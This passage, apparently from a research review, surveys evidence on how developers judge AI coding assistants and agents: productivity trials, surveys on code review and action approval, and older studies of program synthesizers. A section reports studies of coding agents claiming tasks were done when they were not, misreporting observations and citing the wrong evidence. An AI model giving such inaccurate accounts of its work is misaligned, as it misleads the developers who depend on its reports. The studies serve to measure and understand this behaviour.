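The programmers without Copilot watched a one-minute video about it and then guessed how much it would have helped them. Their average estimate was 35%, the same as that of the programmers who had used Copilot on a real task. In METR's trial, the developers' average estimate moved only from 24% to 20%. In both trials, people may have reported what they had expected all along.

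*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) recorded beliefs about speed and understanding in an experiment where 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used a coding agent, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did worse on questions about their own code. They also reported understanding it less, so their beliefs about this were at least in the right direction. They still preferred agents for being quick and easy to use. Because everyone had some AI help, the experiment does not show whether using the agent was faster than working without AI.

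### The February 2026 follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI allowed, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time and new developers an estimated 4% less. The intervals for both estimates include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new ones.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helped. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

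A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 80% on the other four, which is 38% overall. If she leaves those four out of the trial to avoid being randomly assigned to do them by hand, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

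This argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. If their guesses were no better than chance, holding back tasks would not bias the result. The forecasts in the first trial suggest that their guesses are better than chance, which supports METR's view that the follow-up underestimates the benefit. The size of the underestimate is unknown because nobody measured the missing tasks.

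Holding back tasks is evidence of reliance, since these developers gave up paid work to avoid the risk of having to do it without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so it would have paid $900 for those 18 extra hours instead of $2,700. The pay cut probably led developers to hold back more tasks. Holding back a task isn't evidence that the reliance was justified, because a developer who wrongly believed that AI would save 18 hours would hold back the same task.

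Coding agents also made working time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and struggled to say how much time each task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

### Speed and value

A programmer can be right about how much faster AI makes her work and still overestimate how much more valuable that work becomes. In a note on measuring the effects of AI, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and making pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, and the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work.

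The engineer now finishes the old day's work of four documents and four pull requests in six hours instead of eight, which is 33% faster. The new day's output of four documents and eight pull requests would have taken twelve hours before, a gain of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between 33% and 50%. For example, if the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

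The gap widens when AI makes a task so quick that people do work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a worker spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and AI doesn't help with the rest of her work. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. If nobody needed the website, her work may be no more valuable than before.

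METR's ordering also assumes that people know where AI helps. Someone who shifts her time to tasks where AI is slower than she thinks may lose value while believing she is working faster.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents also put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

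The lower figures for value may be inaccurate. METR designed two of the value questions to produce nearly equivalent answers, but they did not. It also examined seven respondents who reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while its own staff and their contacts were much more likely to take part.

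METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively attributes this to the staff correcting their estimates because they knew about its earlier findings. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may have helped less with their work.

Estimates based only on tasks done with AI can be higher still. In a separate analysis of transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that they completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with the agent Claude Code. METR describes this as a soft upper limit on their true gain, because people choose which tasks to give an agent and might not have done some of them without it.

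### Measured effects in 2026

Because the slowdown of early 2025 was measured with much weaker models, it does not describe the tools of late 2026. Developers now delegate whole tasks that agents could not complete in early 2025. More recent measurements mostly show gains, though few are as well controlled as METR's first trial. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, finds that the apparent size of the benefit depends partly on how researchers measure and report productivity.

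*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase.

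Other changes at the company could have contributed to this increase, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, relative to coworkers' output in the same months. In their main estimate, AI raised output by 46%. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet started gave smaller increases, averaging about 14% and 18% over the months after adoption, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

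Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising as the developer used it more, and reached about twice its earlier level after nine months. Part of this growth may come from better models, or from productive developers choosing to use AI more. But if some of it comes from learning to use the tools, a developer who tries an agent for a week and sees little benefit could be right about that week and still underestimate how much time the agent would save her later.

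Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant. This is consistent with METR's earlier finding of a slowdown in large, mature projects, though the company's newer repositories also used more modern technology. Developers who generalize from a new project may therefore overestimate how much AI will help with an old one.

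The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, but this does not show that the extra code was useful, and it leaves out the work of checking that code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a review with a written comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

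Finished software may also increase less than code does. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found smaller gains in projects and releases than in commits, the individual changes that developers save. They also found more new applications without a matching rise in total use.

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of Figma Make, a tool that builds prototypes from written requests. Among participants who completed the tasks, those with the tool took about 20% less time. The researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool. Comparing only people who finished can also be misleading if the tool affects who finishes.

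Even developers who correctly judge their own savings may overlook time that their colleagues lose. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked technical workers how many hours they had saved or lost by using coding agents, but this did not cover time spent on other people's AI-generated work. Of the 299 people who answered a separate question about that work, 55% said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and it took an average of 1.6 hours a week.

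## Surveys, interviews and logs from users of coding agents

A programmer using code completion judges a few lines at a time, with the rest of the program in view. A coding agent may change a dozen files and run commands that nobody watches, then write its own summary of what it did. The user has to judge the changes, the commands and the summary, and any of these can be wrong while the others are fine. For example, an agent can write correct code but delete a database while testing it, or make a sound change and describe it falsely.

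The trials in the previous section timed tasks but did not examine these judgements. Most evidence about the judgements comes from surveys, interviews and records of work sessions.

### Checking code and approving actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers who were using agents in August and September 2026. The researchers recruited 124 of them through referrals and social media, mainly LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Half used agents daily, and the median respondent had used them for a year.

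Of the developers who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, and 55% had difficulty reviewing changes that were large or touched many files. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. As the cost model shows, developers can approve such code without overestimating the agent.

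Agents also ask for permission before actions such as running a command or opening a file of passwords, unless the user has allowed those actions in advance. The researchers asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The share who often did so was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%).

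The 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code did not seem to review its actions more carefully than the other developers did. Among these 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The sample is too small to rule out a real difference, since the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.41 to 1.42.

These percentages do not count mistakes, since approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is sensible. The researchers treat the habit as one that may or may not be justified. However, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. This is harder to explain as sensible, because higher stakes should make checking more worthwhile. These developers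 may have had other protections, such as running the agent where it could do no damage, or they may have been careless.

Developers who knew about the risks of agents were not more careful. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve actions without close review may be more likely to run into incidents, so the difference doesn't show that knowing about the risks makes people careless.

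The survey also provides evidence about the specificity of developers' trust, in Lee and See's sense. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from close supervision to independent work. They gave agents the most autonomy in testing and documentation and the least in planning, but average differences between activities explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, while differences between developers explained about 28%.

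This looks like trust in the agent as a whole, with little regard for the task, but developers may also be adjusting their trust to suit their own projects. The remaining 70% of the variance includes each developer's own pattern across activities, combined with measurement error. A developer whose project has excellent tests and chaotic documentation might rightly trust the agent with activities where a colleague on another project shouldn't.

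### When the report overstates the work

In the same survey, 41% of respondents said they often saw agents claim a task was complete when parts were missing or broken. Respondents could report only the false claims they noticed, so this figure is a poor measure of how often such claims occur.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports of their work with the session records. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a collection from developers who had agreed to log their conversations with agents in public code repositories. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one, for a total of 435. One researcher checked the claims in each report against the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the results. They called a claim unfaithful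 if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than the records established, but not merely because a test was missing.

Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37%), and 100 of those reports contained more than one. Most individual claims were sound. They also built an automatic checker, and its reported accuracy figures imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims used to test it were unfaithful, or roughly one in five. A user who believes every claim will therefore usually be right about any single one, but more than a third of reports will give her at least one belief that the records do not support.

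The 37% is a share of reports and the survey's 41% is a share of developers, so neither figure confirms the other.

Yang and colleagues analysed a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. A user had challenged each one, and the agent had then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
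| Misreported observation | 13% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | The agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several kinds.

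Few of these cases involved invented work. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had really merged the changes and passed 225 tests. In another case, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung on the user's next attempt. In both cases, a developer checking whether the agent had really done the work would have found passing tests, but those tests did not check what the agent claimed.

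The shares in the table depend on which false claims users noticed. Users can easily spot a missing feature, but they may never challenge a wrong explanation of a bug, particularly if the bug disappears anyway. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than of the ones users caught.

Resolving a claim after a user challenged it took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude whatever the user did between messages, such as testing the program. The figures also exclude claims that nobody challenged, which could do more harm because a later developer or another agent may take them as a record of what is finished.

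The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters working in public, and the collection dates from April 2026, so the error rate may differ for company code and for current models. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of agents' misbehaviour. That share could grow without false reports becoming more common if other faults became rarer. The growth would still matter, because users have less reason to doubt an agent's reports when it rarely fails at the work.

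### Rules of thumb

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 to learn how people cope with this checking. They recruited the developers through professional contacts and those people's contacts. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. All but one of the 17 developers used agents several times a week.

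Participants rarely watched an agent while it worked. They preferred to give it small tasks and inspect the result, and they used four rules of thumb to keep the inspection short:

- If the agent's plan is good, its work will follow the plan.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
- A quick look at the output or the summary will reveal any problems.
- In unfamiliar territory, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

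Users can miss an agent's mistake even if they check its tests, summary and plan. When one agent pushed its work to the wrong repository, its tests had passed and its summary read "Done", and a plan to merge and push the changes would have looked fine.

One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their outputs agreed. Some Copilot users counted repeated suggestions from a single model, but agreement between two models is a better check because they are less likely to share a fault. Both may still misinterpret an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

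The rule about unfamiliar territory is the most worrying of the four, because developers who follow it trust the agent most in the areas they know least about. One participant had shipped a feature in the programming language Go, which they had not known a month earlier. They said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but admitted they were no judge of Go. Another said that with an unfamiliar library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine over one's own judgement.

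On a more charitable reading, based on the cost model, a developer could sensibly check less in Go than in Python while believing that the agent is equally good at both. An unfamiliar language makes code slower to check, but also slower to write by hand. Suppose that writing the code takes 120 minutes instead of the 30 in the earlier example, checking takes 40 instead of 6, and an accepted error wastes 240 instead of 150. Skipping the check then becomes worthwhile once the agent succeeds 67% of the time, compared with 95% in the familiar language.

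She would be wrong to treat her failure to find faults as evidence that there are none. The Go programmer did check, but the check was weak, so "looked legit" is less reassuring than it sounds. Developers are also unlikely to correct such a belief, because they cannot see the errors that would count against it. It is unclear from the interviews which of these two things was happening, because nobody compared the agents' work in familiar and unfamiliar languages.

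Not all participants followed these rules. One was happy to let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. Both practices fit the view that checking should depend on how serious an error would be. The participants were seventeen heavy users at well-funded companies, so their answers are evidence that some developers follow these rules but not of how many do.

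### Why trust rises with use

For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026. They advertised the survey through their own networks and 21 LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. They classed the 171 respondents who used agents at least monthly as agent users, and 69 others as non-users. People who used agents more also trusted them more, with a correlation of 0.58 between an index of trust and an index of use.

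Some of this correlation comes from how the researchers built the index, which averages people's answers to four statements: that AI tools make them more productive, that the tools are over-hyped (scored in reverse), that they let the tools do more as they gain experience, and that they trust the tools more than themselves for many tasks. Ververs and colleagues concede that agreement with the statements about productivity and experience rises with use almost by definition. But answers to the other two also moved toward trust, so the pattern is not just an artefact.

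Ververs and colleagues think developers learn from experience that the tools deserve trust. The same correlation could arise from habituation, if users who seldom see a problem stop looking for one, or from selection, if enthusiasts use agents more in the first place while people who had a bad start give up and remain sceptical.

Users who are learning what agents can do should come to trust them more on tasks they do well and less on tasks they don't. Users did distinguish between tasks more than non-users, but this is weak evidence that they had learned where agents fail. On a scale from 1 (the human alone should do the task) to 5 (the agent alone should), users' averages ranged from 1.4 for deciding what counts as acceptable use of AI to 4.2 for building throwaway prototypes, while non-users' averages ranged only from 1.2 to 2.9. The tasks that users kept for themselves were mostly decisions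 and responsibilities, such as judging whether a change was ready to ship, and people may want a human to make that decision even if the agent would make it well.

Evidence for habituation is mixed too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times. Among its own respondents, those who gave agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the actions they approved, a pattern found in 48 of 77 comparisons. However, it also cites records from millions of sessions with the agent Claude Code, in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking but also interrupted it more often. Fading attention is unlikely to cause more interruptions. These users may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, although an agent that runs longer on its own also gives its user more occasions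 to interrupt.

Users can trust an agent with more work and still check what it produces. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 119 software practitioners about their use of language models. Many said they turned to a model before consulting documentation or colleagues, but still verified its output. Similarly, in the survey by Ververs and colleagues, worry about becoming too reliant on AI did not fall as use rose, and 58% of agent users had this worry.

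The explanation that enthusiasts use agents more is the hardest to rule out, because each respondent answered only once. It probably isn't the only explanation, since 68% of agent users agreed that they themselves let AI tools do more as they gained experience. But they were reporting from memory, and the change they described could reflect habituation as well as learning. To distinguish habituation from learning, researchers would have to follow developers over time and compare each one's trust with how often the agent succeeded on their tasks.

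### Stated and observed reliance

How much checking developers report depends a great deal on what they are asked. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026, recruited through LinkedIn, Facebook and Discord. Nearly 90% said they regularly verified AI-generated code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of it, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand. One developer could truthfully give all three answers, because verifying can mean anything from running the program once to reading every line. Respondents may also overstate their checking because they know which answer sounds responsible.

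A newer problem is that a bot or language model may answer the survey. *From Delegation to Action Approval* kept 203 of 583 submissions. It excluded many because the respondent finished too quickly or answered twice, and five because the respondent identified itself as a bot or a language model. An answer in one rejected submission began, "A strong survey response would be:".

Records of behaviour avoid these problems but have others. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used activity logs from JetBrains code editors, covering October 2022 to October 2024. It compared 400 devices whose owners used the editor's built-in AI assistant every month from April 2024 with 400 devices on which nobody had ever used it. It also surveyed 62 developers who used AI tools, out of 1,231 invited.

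Typing rose by an average of 587 characters a month on AI users' devices and by 75 on non-users' devices. Deletions rose by 102 a month for AI users and by 7.6 for non-users. For every 100 extra characters, AI users made about 17 extra deletions and non-users about 10. In the survey, 82% of respondents felt that AI had made them more productive, but half saw no change in how often they edited their code. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes developers' work in ways they often fail to notice.

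The data don't fully support that conclusion. The survey respondents and the device owners were separate samples, so no one's answers can be compared with their own logs. The two results are also compatible, because 44% of respondents said they edited more often, and an average can rise even if half the group stays the same. The people who adopted the assistant were also more active to begin with, and some people counted as non-users may have been using ChatGPT in a browser.

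The logs are even weaker evidence about reliance. A developer may delete a lot of code because she checks it carefully, or because she accepted it too readily and had to remove it later. In the survey, 61% of respondents said they had come to rely more on AI tools since they started, but counts of keystrokes and pasted text cannot confirm or refute that.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, try to measure reliance more directly, by estimating how much of the work a person hands over. Software records the person's clicks, keystrokes and screen, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps. The model then replaces each step that involved AI with the steps an average person would have needed without it. If the real session had *n* steps and the imagined one has *m*, then

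offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose a session has 150 steps, 17 of which involved AI, and the model estimates that each of those 17 would have taken eight steps by hand. By that estimate, the session would have taken 133 + 17 × 8 = 269 steps without AI, so the score is (269 − 150)/269, or 0.44, meaning the person avoided 44% of the steps.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the offloading score on 40 freelance programmers, hired through Upwork to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a good measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group. The score averaged 0.45 in the one-hour group and 0.31 in the four-hour group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.018). AI produced 15% of the code in the one-hour group and 5% in the four-hour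 group, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.072). Participants' ratings of their mental load barely differed between the groups.

Mental load is how hard the work felt. Someone can rely heavily on AI and still find a one-hour deadline exhausting, so the study does not show that people misjudge their own reliance. The results for the score and for the share of code are also too close to show that either is the better measure.

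People in the one-hour group used the AI's output with little or no change in 26% of interactions, compared with 12% in the four-hour group. The two groups had much the same tools, and presumably much the same beliefs about them. Reliance can evidently change with the deadline, so a developer who accepts an agent's work unchanged when short of time does not necessarily trust it more.

A high score does not mean that the person relied on AI too much. Padmakumar and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance by asking participants ten questions about how their own programs worked. Those who had offloaded more tended to answer slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.145, and with 40 people its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.17. The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out 11 people who had offloaded a lot and still understood their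 programs well, but leaving out people who don't fit a trend strengthens it whatever the cause.

Five of those 11 said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build. They relied on it where they knew least, as the Go programmer did, but they came away understanding the result. One described planning with the model in a long back-and-forth, which suggests that how people use an agent for unfamiliar work may matter more than how much they use it.

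### Beliefs formed on older models

At the doubling rate METR had been finding, the length of the tasks agents can complete grows eightfold in a year. Someone who gave up on agents a year ago because the tools could not handle more than an hour's work would now be wrong to rule them out for many tasks that take a full working day.

Current users also decide against using agents based on their estimates of time and effort. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 59% of developers worked without an agent when they thought that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% did so when they thought that guiding the agent would take more effort than the task. METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge time saved, and even a correct judgement may become outdated when a new model is released.

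There is some evidence that active users keep up with what agents can do. Before running their survey, Ververs and colleagues studied what four well-known programmers had written about working with agents in 2025, and used it to predict how users in 2026 would divide 15 tasks between themselves and the agent. Eleven predictions held, two were inconclusive and two failed. The failed predictions concerned judging which information matters for a task and splitting the work into pieces that a person can review. The programmers had kept both jobs for themselves in 2025, but users in 2026 shared them with the agent. Ververs and colleagues link both changes to improvements in the agents. The comparison is loose because it sets four expert writers against 171 other people, but the changes are what one would expect if users were noticing what had improved.

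Non-users thought agents should do much less. On the same five-point scale, their average for mechanical clean-up of code was 2.8, compared with 4.0 for users. Outdated beliefs could explain this, especially among the 27 respondents who had tried an agent once or twice and then stopped. But another 29 had never used one, so they had no old experience to mislead them. Non-users may also have preferred to clean up code themselves even if they thought an agent could do it, since the question was who *should* do each task. Nobody asked them when they had last tried an agent or which model it ran on.

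People who use agents every day may also keep habits they learned from earlier versions. In 2025, one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent would start "doing random things" after half an hour to an hour of work, so starting a fresh session was a sensible precaution then. A year later, 37% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* still often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. Agents may still lose track of the task in long sessions, or some developers may restart them sooner than they now need to.

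There is little direct evidence that people fail to update their beliefs about agents after a new release. None of these studies compared the same developers' answers before and after a release, and the survey of delegation and approval excluded people who had stopped using agents, who are the most likely to hold an outdated view. Without such a comparison, researchers can't tell a belief that was once true from a dislike that never depended on the evidence. They could do so by asking developers which of a fixed set of tasks an agent would complete, repeating the question after a new release, and running the agent on the tasks both times. Developers who had failed to update would give the same answers even though the agent's results had improved.

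## Designs tested on example-based synthesizers

A programmer who keeps asking SnipPy for `sum = sum + i` wrongly believes that it can write such loop statements. A designer could correct the belief, for example with a message explaining why the request failed. Another option is to make errors easier to find, so that wrong beliefs do less harm. The designer could also change the tool to make the belief true, as SnipPy's successor LooPy did for many loops.

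Each of these aims needs different evidence, although they are easy to confuse because a design that achieves any of them will probably help users solve more tasks. If a design corrects beliefs, users should become better at predicting what the tool can do. If it exposes errors, they should accept fewer wrong programs, whatever they believe about the tool. If it changes the tool, the specifications people naturally give should succeed more often.

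### Showing users what the search has tried

To give users a more accurate mental model of failed searches, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Program Synthesis*, showed them which programs the search had tried. Their tool writes regular expressions. It starts from an empty expression, fills in one piece at a time, and can test more than 20,000 complete expressions in 20 seconds. Nobody could read them all, so the tool offers three views with increasing detail:

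- A line chart, updated during the search, shows how many of the user's examples each expression satisfies.
- A sample view lists a few of the expressions, such as those that satisfy the most examples. It also shows how often the search managed to satisfy each example. If almost nothing satisfies one of them, that example may contain a mistake or be too complex.
- A search tree groups the expressions by structure. One branch might contain every expression that joins two parts, and another every expression that offers a choice between two parts. Darker branches are those where the search has tried more expressions.

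Suppose a user wants an expression that accepts comma-separated numbers such as "1,23,5" but rejects "12,". The search tries 6,612 expressions and finds nothing. The tree shows her that the search has spent most of its time on choices and negations, which seem irrelevant. She can exclude those branches and tell the tool to start with expressions that join two parts.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design on 18 students. Each student had 20 minutes to do one task with it and 20 minutes to do another with Regae, the regular-expression tool that novices had struggled with. The numbers who succeeded were as follows.

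| Expression to find | Search shown | Regae alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or ten digits | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| A month from 01 to 12 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Comma-separated numbers | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The overall difference, 11 successes against 5, was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The difference on the two harder tasks combined was significant (p = 0.04), but the researchers turned to this comparison after finding no significant overall difference, which makes it less convincing.

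It is also unclear whether the students succeeded because they understood the synthesizer better. Ten said they had gained insight into the search, but nobody asked them to predict what the synthesizer would do. The design also gave them new ways to steer the search, which 11 valued, and three said the partial expressions gave them ideas about the solution. Testing a version with the same views but no new controls would have helped to separate these explanations.

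In one case the display clearly corrected a participant's belief, though the belief was about the task. He thought that the expression for months needed a repetition operator, and told the tool to try that first. After seeing the tool reject thousands of such expressions, he realized that the idea would not work. Eight of the 18 participants started with a wrong idea about the solution, and some took much longer than he did to abandon it.

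Participants preferred the views that showed them what to do next. Thirteen liked the search tree best, and five preferred the samples. Nobody chose the line chart, which showed that the search was making progress but not how to help it.

Of the seven participants who failed with the new design, three came close. One had an expression that accepted every month except December. A person could fix this in seconds, but the synthesizer's search slows down as expressions grow, because each added piece multiplies the number of possible expressions. Three participants complained that the tool needed too much guidance at the end, when they believed they already knew the answer. Someone with an accurate mental model of the tool would have typed the rest by hand at that point. This would have counted as a failure in the study, because the synthesizer had to produce the final expression.

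### Explaining the user's mistakes

Lee (2017), in *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example*, tried to correct users more directly, with messages about their mistakes. To find out what those mistakes were, Lee recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay, and had them build programs in a table. Each column held one example, and each row held one step from input to output.

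The tool could learn only small steps. To pick the words longer than two letters from "be, are, I, some", a participant had to add a row with the word lengths (2, 3, 1, 4) and another that marked each word true or false. Lee found seven kinds of mistake in the work of the 30 people who finished the study.

| Mistake | Times found | Unresolved when the participant gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a necessary step | 92 | 30 |
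| Giving examples that fit several programs | 29 | 11 |
| Giving inconsistent values, or values in the wrong format | 28 | 8 |
| Adding an unnecessary step | 15 | 5 |
| Writing a formula instead of a value | 11 | 7 |
| Teaching steps that add up to the wrong program | 3 | 2 |
| Leaving an example empty | 2 | 0 |

Lee gives a total of 246 mistakes, but these counts add up to 180, so the table may be incomplete. Leaving out a step was still by far the most common mistake. Participants who did this overestimated how much the tool could work out at once. Those who typed formulas misunderstood what kind of specification it needed.

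One group of participants saw only how many programs the tool had found. The other also received advice based on the likely mistake, such as a reminder that selecting words requires a row of true and false values. Averaged over the five main tasks, 88% of participants with the advice succeeded, compared with 45% of those without it. Participants with the advice also needed about 4 attempts per task instead of 16.

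But these figures cover only the 30 people who finished, out of 161 who started. Lee kept no records of the others. If the two versions led different kinds of people to drop out, the comparison could be badly misleading.

Lee's second experiment, with 133 people, did include the dropouts. When the tool found no program, it guessed what the user was trying to do, for example a calculation with several operations. Clicking on the guess gave one group a fact about the tool, such as that it can learn only one arithmetic operation per step. A second group got an instruction, such as to add a row with the intermediate values. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

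This design separated two kinds of help well. The fact corrects the user's belief about the tool, while the instruction helps the user repair the specification even if they never learn what was wrong. Neither had a significant effect on how far people got or how many tasks they solved. People who got both rated the feedback as more helpful than those who got neither, but this difference was borderline when Lee compared the two groups directly.

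Many users never saw the explanations, because they clicked on only 37% of the guesses. The second version of the tool also had more features, and Lee suspects that it overloaded people. About 70% dropped out. With roughly 33 people per group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect, but it does not support the large effect found among the 30 people who finished.

### Asking about cases where programs disagree

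A user who misunderstands a synthesizer can still get the right result if its errors are easy to find. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, by Mayer, Soares and colleagues, describes two aids for finding errors that they built into FlashProg, a tool that extracts data from documents. The user highlights a few items, and FlashProg finds a program that highlights the rest.

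FlashProg lets users browse the programs that fit their examples. It describes its top-ranked program in English, partly in response to Lau's report that users complained about arcane instructions. When users click part of the description, FlashProg shows up to five alternatives and how many highlights each would add or remove.

The other aid asks the user questions. FlashProg compares its preferred program with up to ten alternatives that also fit the examples. It runs them on the user's document and finds a place where their results differ.

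In one example, a user wants to extract the authors from a bibliography. Suppose she highlights two authors who have one initial each. One program that fits her examples starts each name at the initial nearest the surname, while another starts at the first initial. Both give the same results until they reach C. D. Richards, where one highlights "D. Richards" and the other "C. D. Richards". FlashProg then prompts her to choose between the two or select "nothing". If she chooses "C. D. Richards", her choice becomes a new example, which eliminates every program that would drop the first initial. FlashProg then searches again and prompts her again if the remaining programs still give different results.

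The user has to look at only one name, and she doesn't need to read code or know how the tool works. She also has to choose between two names, so she can't just answer yes. Zhang and colleagues mention that users of Peridot, an older tool that asked them to confirm its guesses, tended to answer yes to everything.

FlashProg's questions cannot reveal every error. If all the programs it compares make the same mistake, their outputs won't differ there, so FlashProg won't ask about it. It also can't ask about a kind of name that doesn't appear in the document.

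Mayer and colleagues tested both aids on 29 people, most of whom could program. Each person worked on three files, one with the basic interface, one with browsing added and one with questions added. The researchers counted errors at 31 places they had chosen in advance as needing attention.

People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic interface (p = 0.01), and completion times did not differ significantly. Browsing also seemed to reduce errors, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06). Twenty-seven people used the questions, but only 13 of the 29 opened the program description when they had it, and nine of those 13 did not report using the alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people in the browsing condition may simply have spent longer looking at the screen and noticed more errors.

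People were also somewhat more confident in their results after using the questions (p = 0.07), but not after browsing. Ideally, confidence would have risen only where the results were right. Mayer and colleagues report that people with more errors tended to be less confident, and take this as a sign that the confidence was justified. But the correlation was weak (−0.25, p = 0.07), and it combined results from different interfaces. If the questions reduce errors and also make everyone who uses them more confident, a negative correlation will appear even if those users are as confident in wrong results as in right ones. Comparing right and wrong results from the same interface would rule this out, but the researchers do not report doing so.

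Neither aid significantly raised participants' trust in the program for *other* files. That was reasonable, because the questions had tested the program only on the file in front of them. But the result is weak evidence that participants recognized this limit, because 29 people are too few to rule out a modest rise in trust.

### Marking programs and marking examples

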